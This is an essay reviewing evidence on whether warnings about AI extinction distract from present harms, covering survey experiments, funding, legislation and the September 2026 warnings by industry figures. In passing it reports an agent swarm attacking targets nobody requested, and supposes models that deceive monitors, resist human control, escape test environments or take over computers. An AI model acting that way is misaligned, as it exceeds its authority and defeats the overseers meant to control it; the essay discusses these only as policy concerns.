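Swoboda and colleagues cite the legislative record of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The veto is now a weaker example because in September 2025 he signed a narrower law that requires developers of such models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He also kept signing bills about present harms.

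Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger can increase attention to another. They accept that some distraction is possible but conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

Their verdict is fair given the evidence critics had offered, which was mostly assertion. But their version of the argument requires more than it needs to, since the conclusion would be true if just one of the four effects drew attention away from present harms. Also, when hardly anyone has looked for an effect, a lack of evidence for it is only weak evidence against it.

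One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The institute would look better if the distraction argument failed. This is a reason to check the paper's examples, most of which are public events, but it doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

### Do warnings of extinction change what people worry about?

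Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument in three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not change them unnoticed after seeing the results.

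Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how big their impact would be.

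The table shows how reading headlines about extinction changed ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. If the distraction argument is right, the changes should be negative. The P value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The P values are adjusted for the number of comparisons, because dozens of comparisons will produce a few striking results by luck. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

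| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

The only negative number is the fall in Study 2, and its P value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. That threshold is arbitrary, and 0.049 would be practically the same evidence, so the fall deserves to be taken seriously. Study 3 gives a better reason to doubt it, because it was larger and found a slight rise on the same question. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies that the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large fall therefore looks unlikely, but a small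 one is still possible.

Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title. In every group of Study 3, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd, because human extinction would be worse than widespread misinformation. Perhaps they found extinction hard to imagine, or gave high scores to anything that sounded bad. Either way, the only sign of distraction came from the impact question, which seems to be a poor measure.

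The headlines were also a weak treatment. They raised belief in AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. On the ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points and was not significant after adjustment. Since the headlines barely changed people's views on extinction, they were unlikely to change views on biased lending much.

Ratings also allow people to be very worried about everything, but a legislator with time for one hearing or a foundation with money for one grant has to choose. The experiments can't show what happens to funding or legislative time, or how people respond to months of newspaper stories about extinction. The control group also read nothing, so some of the differences may come from reading about AI at all rather than about extinction.

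Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology, once accepted the distraction argument but has since said publicly that he was wrong. He distinguishes distraction in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from distraction in politics, where groups compete to influence policy. He no longer believes in the political kind either, because he has seen the safety and ethics camps benefit from each other's efforts even though they rarely want to work together. His change of mind counts for more than a safety researcher's agreement would, because he remains sceptical about superhuman AI.

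Extinction may be too unpopular a subject to draw attention away from present harms. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The centre recommends that campaigners talk about everyday concerns to create demand for rules that would reduce AI's risks more generally. If campaigners follow that advice, worry about superhuman AI could lead to more public discussion of present harms.

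### Did present harms lose ground after 2023?

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on Grunewald for evidence on politics and money. Grunewald looked for signs of distraction in 2023. Interest in existential risk had jumped that spring, after the release of GPT-4, the open letter calling for a pause and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the safety camp than to its critics.

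The main American AI policy of 2023, President Biden's executive order, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Britain's AI Safety Summit that November gives the distraction argument more support. Three of its four discussions of risks were about subjects connected with existential risk, and the fourth was about threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that an international meeting should concentrate on dangers no country can handle alone, and that other bodies were already dealing with the rest.

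Google search data gave mixed results. In a simple statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of the same size in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation. Most of the other effects were too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

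Funding for present harms seems to have grown. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over what period.

All this evidence is weak, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 made people more interested in almost everything about AI at the same time. Critics of the industry gained Twitter followers faster than before, but they might have gained even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. The figures make it implausible that support for work on present harms suddenly collapsed, but they can't rule out slower or smaller losses.

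More recent evidence also suggests that attention to superhuman AI has not reduced research on present harms. Submissions to the ethics conference FAccT reached a record in 2026, even as donors greatly increased their spending on AI safety. But no total is available for ethics funding, so it is unclear whether the field's budget has grown as fast as its output.

One British decision supports the critics. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That choice directed public staff and money to some risks over others. But the government also put crime and national security first, so fear of superhuman AI was at most part of the reason for the choice.

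The European Union's AI Act covers both present harms and possible future dangers. Its rules for general-purpose models, including extra duties for the most powerful ones, began to apply in August 2025. Three months later, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The Commission attributed the proposed delay to unfinished technical standards and businesses' need for relief from the cost, not to a greater concern with future dangers.

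Opponents of regulation can do more damage to efforts against present harms or the dangers of superhuman AI than those efforts are likely to do to each other. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which included both measures on discrimination and a requirement that companies report safety tests of their most powerful models.

### The warnings of September 2026

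The argument revived after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In posts on 8 September, he accused his former employers of racing towards AI that improves itself and soon becomes superhuman. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt.

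Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He says that in 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

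His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as its staff, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. He committed Anthropic to the first step and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

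Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman also said that OpenAI wouldn't go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know that they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition.

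Two days after the essay, The Intercept published the critics' reply, Lennard's (2026) *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Lennard finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came just as Americans of different political views were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms. She argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk gives them a convenient way to avoid addressing harms people already know about.

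Lennard is right to set the executives' motives aside, because a sincere warning could distract people as much as a cynical one. But a warning can be convenient for companies without distracting anyone. To show that these warnings did, she would need evidence that opposition to data centres weakened afterwards, and she was writing too early to have any. The warnings also had costs for the industry. AI shares had fallen in the preceding days, as she notes, and OpenAI gave up the money it could have raised by going public that year.

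A more persuasive criticism concerns who writes the rules. Berkowitz suggests that a public commitment to safety may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by somebody else. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic, which already does much of the testing he wants the government to require.

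Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff beside them would soon apply for those jobs, and paying them the same would probably require money from Anthropic's backers. Amodei compares the evaluators in his plan to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to admit those supervisors. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

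This is better evidence for one of the four claimed effects than Swoboda and colleagues had. For several days American politicians and journalists discussed a plan that an AI executive had written, and its most prominent supporters were other executives. But Karpf objects that companies would control the remedy, not that people were discussing the wrong danger. He wants government enforcement, and he cites Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission could do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm. People worried about either kind of harm could support such enforcement.

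### Which laws followed?

California enacted several laws on present harms in September, which suggests that the warnings had not pushed those harms aside. On 10 September, two days after Coxon's posts, Newsom signed bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. On 30 September he signed laws to protect workers from the risks of AI, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto?* (2026) also lists new laws on data centres.

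Congress did much less. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, had been negotiating an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. By the end of the month their talks had stalled, and the committee was not going to act before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill. President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

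Even at the height of the alarm about extinction, the only measure Congress seemed at all likely to pass before the elections addressed a present harm. It was a weak measure meant to limit how much AI adds to electricity bills (News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026)). AI companies themselves took most of the action on superhuman AI. For example, Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, and OpenAI paused training.

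This pattern is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts, but September was not a fair test. California's legislature had passed its bills by the end of August, so the warnings could only have affected whether the governor signed or vetoed them. In Washington, the president's opposition and disagreement between the parties are enough to explain why little happened. Next year's bills will be a better test because legislators will have drafted and debated them after the warnings.

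### Could the two camps work together?

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, called it a mistake to separate near-term from long-term concerns about AI, and asked both camps to pay more attention to how those concerns are connected. For example, a regulator that learns to inspect today's hiring software will already have trained staff and legal powers when more dangerous systems arrive.

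A year later Carina Prunkl, who also worked on the paper by Swoboda and colleagues, and Jess Whittlestone argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions:

- whether the research concerns existing or future AI capabilities
- whether the effects will come soon or much later
- how certain the effects are
- how extreme they could be

Mass surveillance shows why it helps to separate these questions. The technology exists now, and a government that used it to crush all opposition could stay in power for generations. A researcher who studies it doesn't clearly belong to either camp. Clearer labels would help such researchers find each other, but funders would still have to decide how to divide a budget between research on surveillance and research on loss of control.

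In 2023, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher added a distinction between judging how serious a particular risk is and arguing about the politics of risk, such as who benefits when people discuss it. They feared that a community unable to separate the two might manage neither short-term nor long-term risks. Much of the argument in September 2026 fits their description. Lennard discussed who benefits from the warnings, while Amodei discussed what a swarm of agents might do, so both could be right.

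The two camps can cooperate most easily on institutions they both need, such as auditing. Buolamwini and Gebru could test face-analysis software because companies sold it to customers, but outsiders can't examine a model during training unless its developer lets them. The same legal right of access could help one team check whether a model treats job applicants unfairly and another check whether it deceives its monitors, even though their tests would be quite different. To meet Karpf's objection, the government could choose the auditors and charge the companies for them.

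Better incident reporting could help address both present harms and the risks of superhuman AI. Public databases miss biased lending that never makes the news, and they can also miss an agent that briefly escapes from its test environment and does no damage. A legal duty to report could cover both cases if the law defined incidents broadly enough, but a rule limited to deaths and very expensive damage would exclude them.

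Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent any kind of harm, but it works less well for larger harms. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, so its owners lose no more from that disaster than from one just large enough to bankrupt the company. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Liability is therefore better suited to biased software, or to an attack on the scale Amodei fears, than to the worst cases.

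Even if researchers cooperated well, they would still have to choose between some priorities. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning bias and toxic language out of a model's training data. Someone concerned with present harms might prioritize this, while someone concerned with existential risk might expect it to achieve nothing, since a polite and even-handed model could still resist human control. The conflict is mild because it is only over money and engineers' time.

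The conflict is sharper when a company decides whether to let anyone download a model. Open release lets independent researchers look for bias without asking permission, and it gives small companies an alternative to relying on a few powerful suppliers. It also lets anyone remove the safeguards, sometimes for very little money, and nobody can recall the copies. The company could give the model to approved researchers first, but someone would have to decide which of the company's critics to approve.
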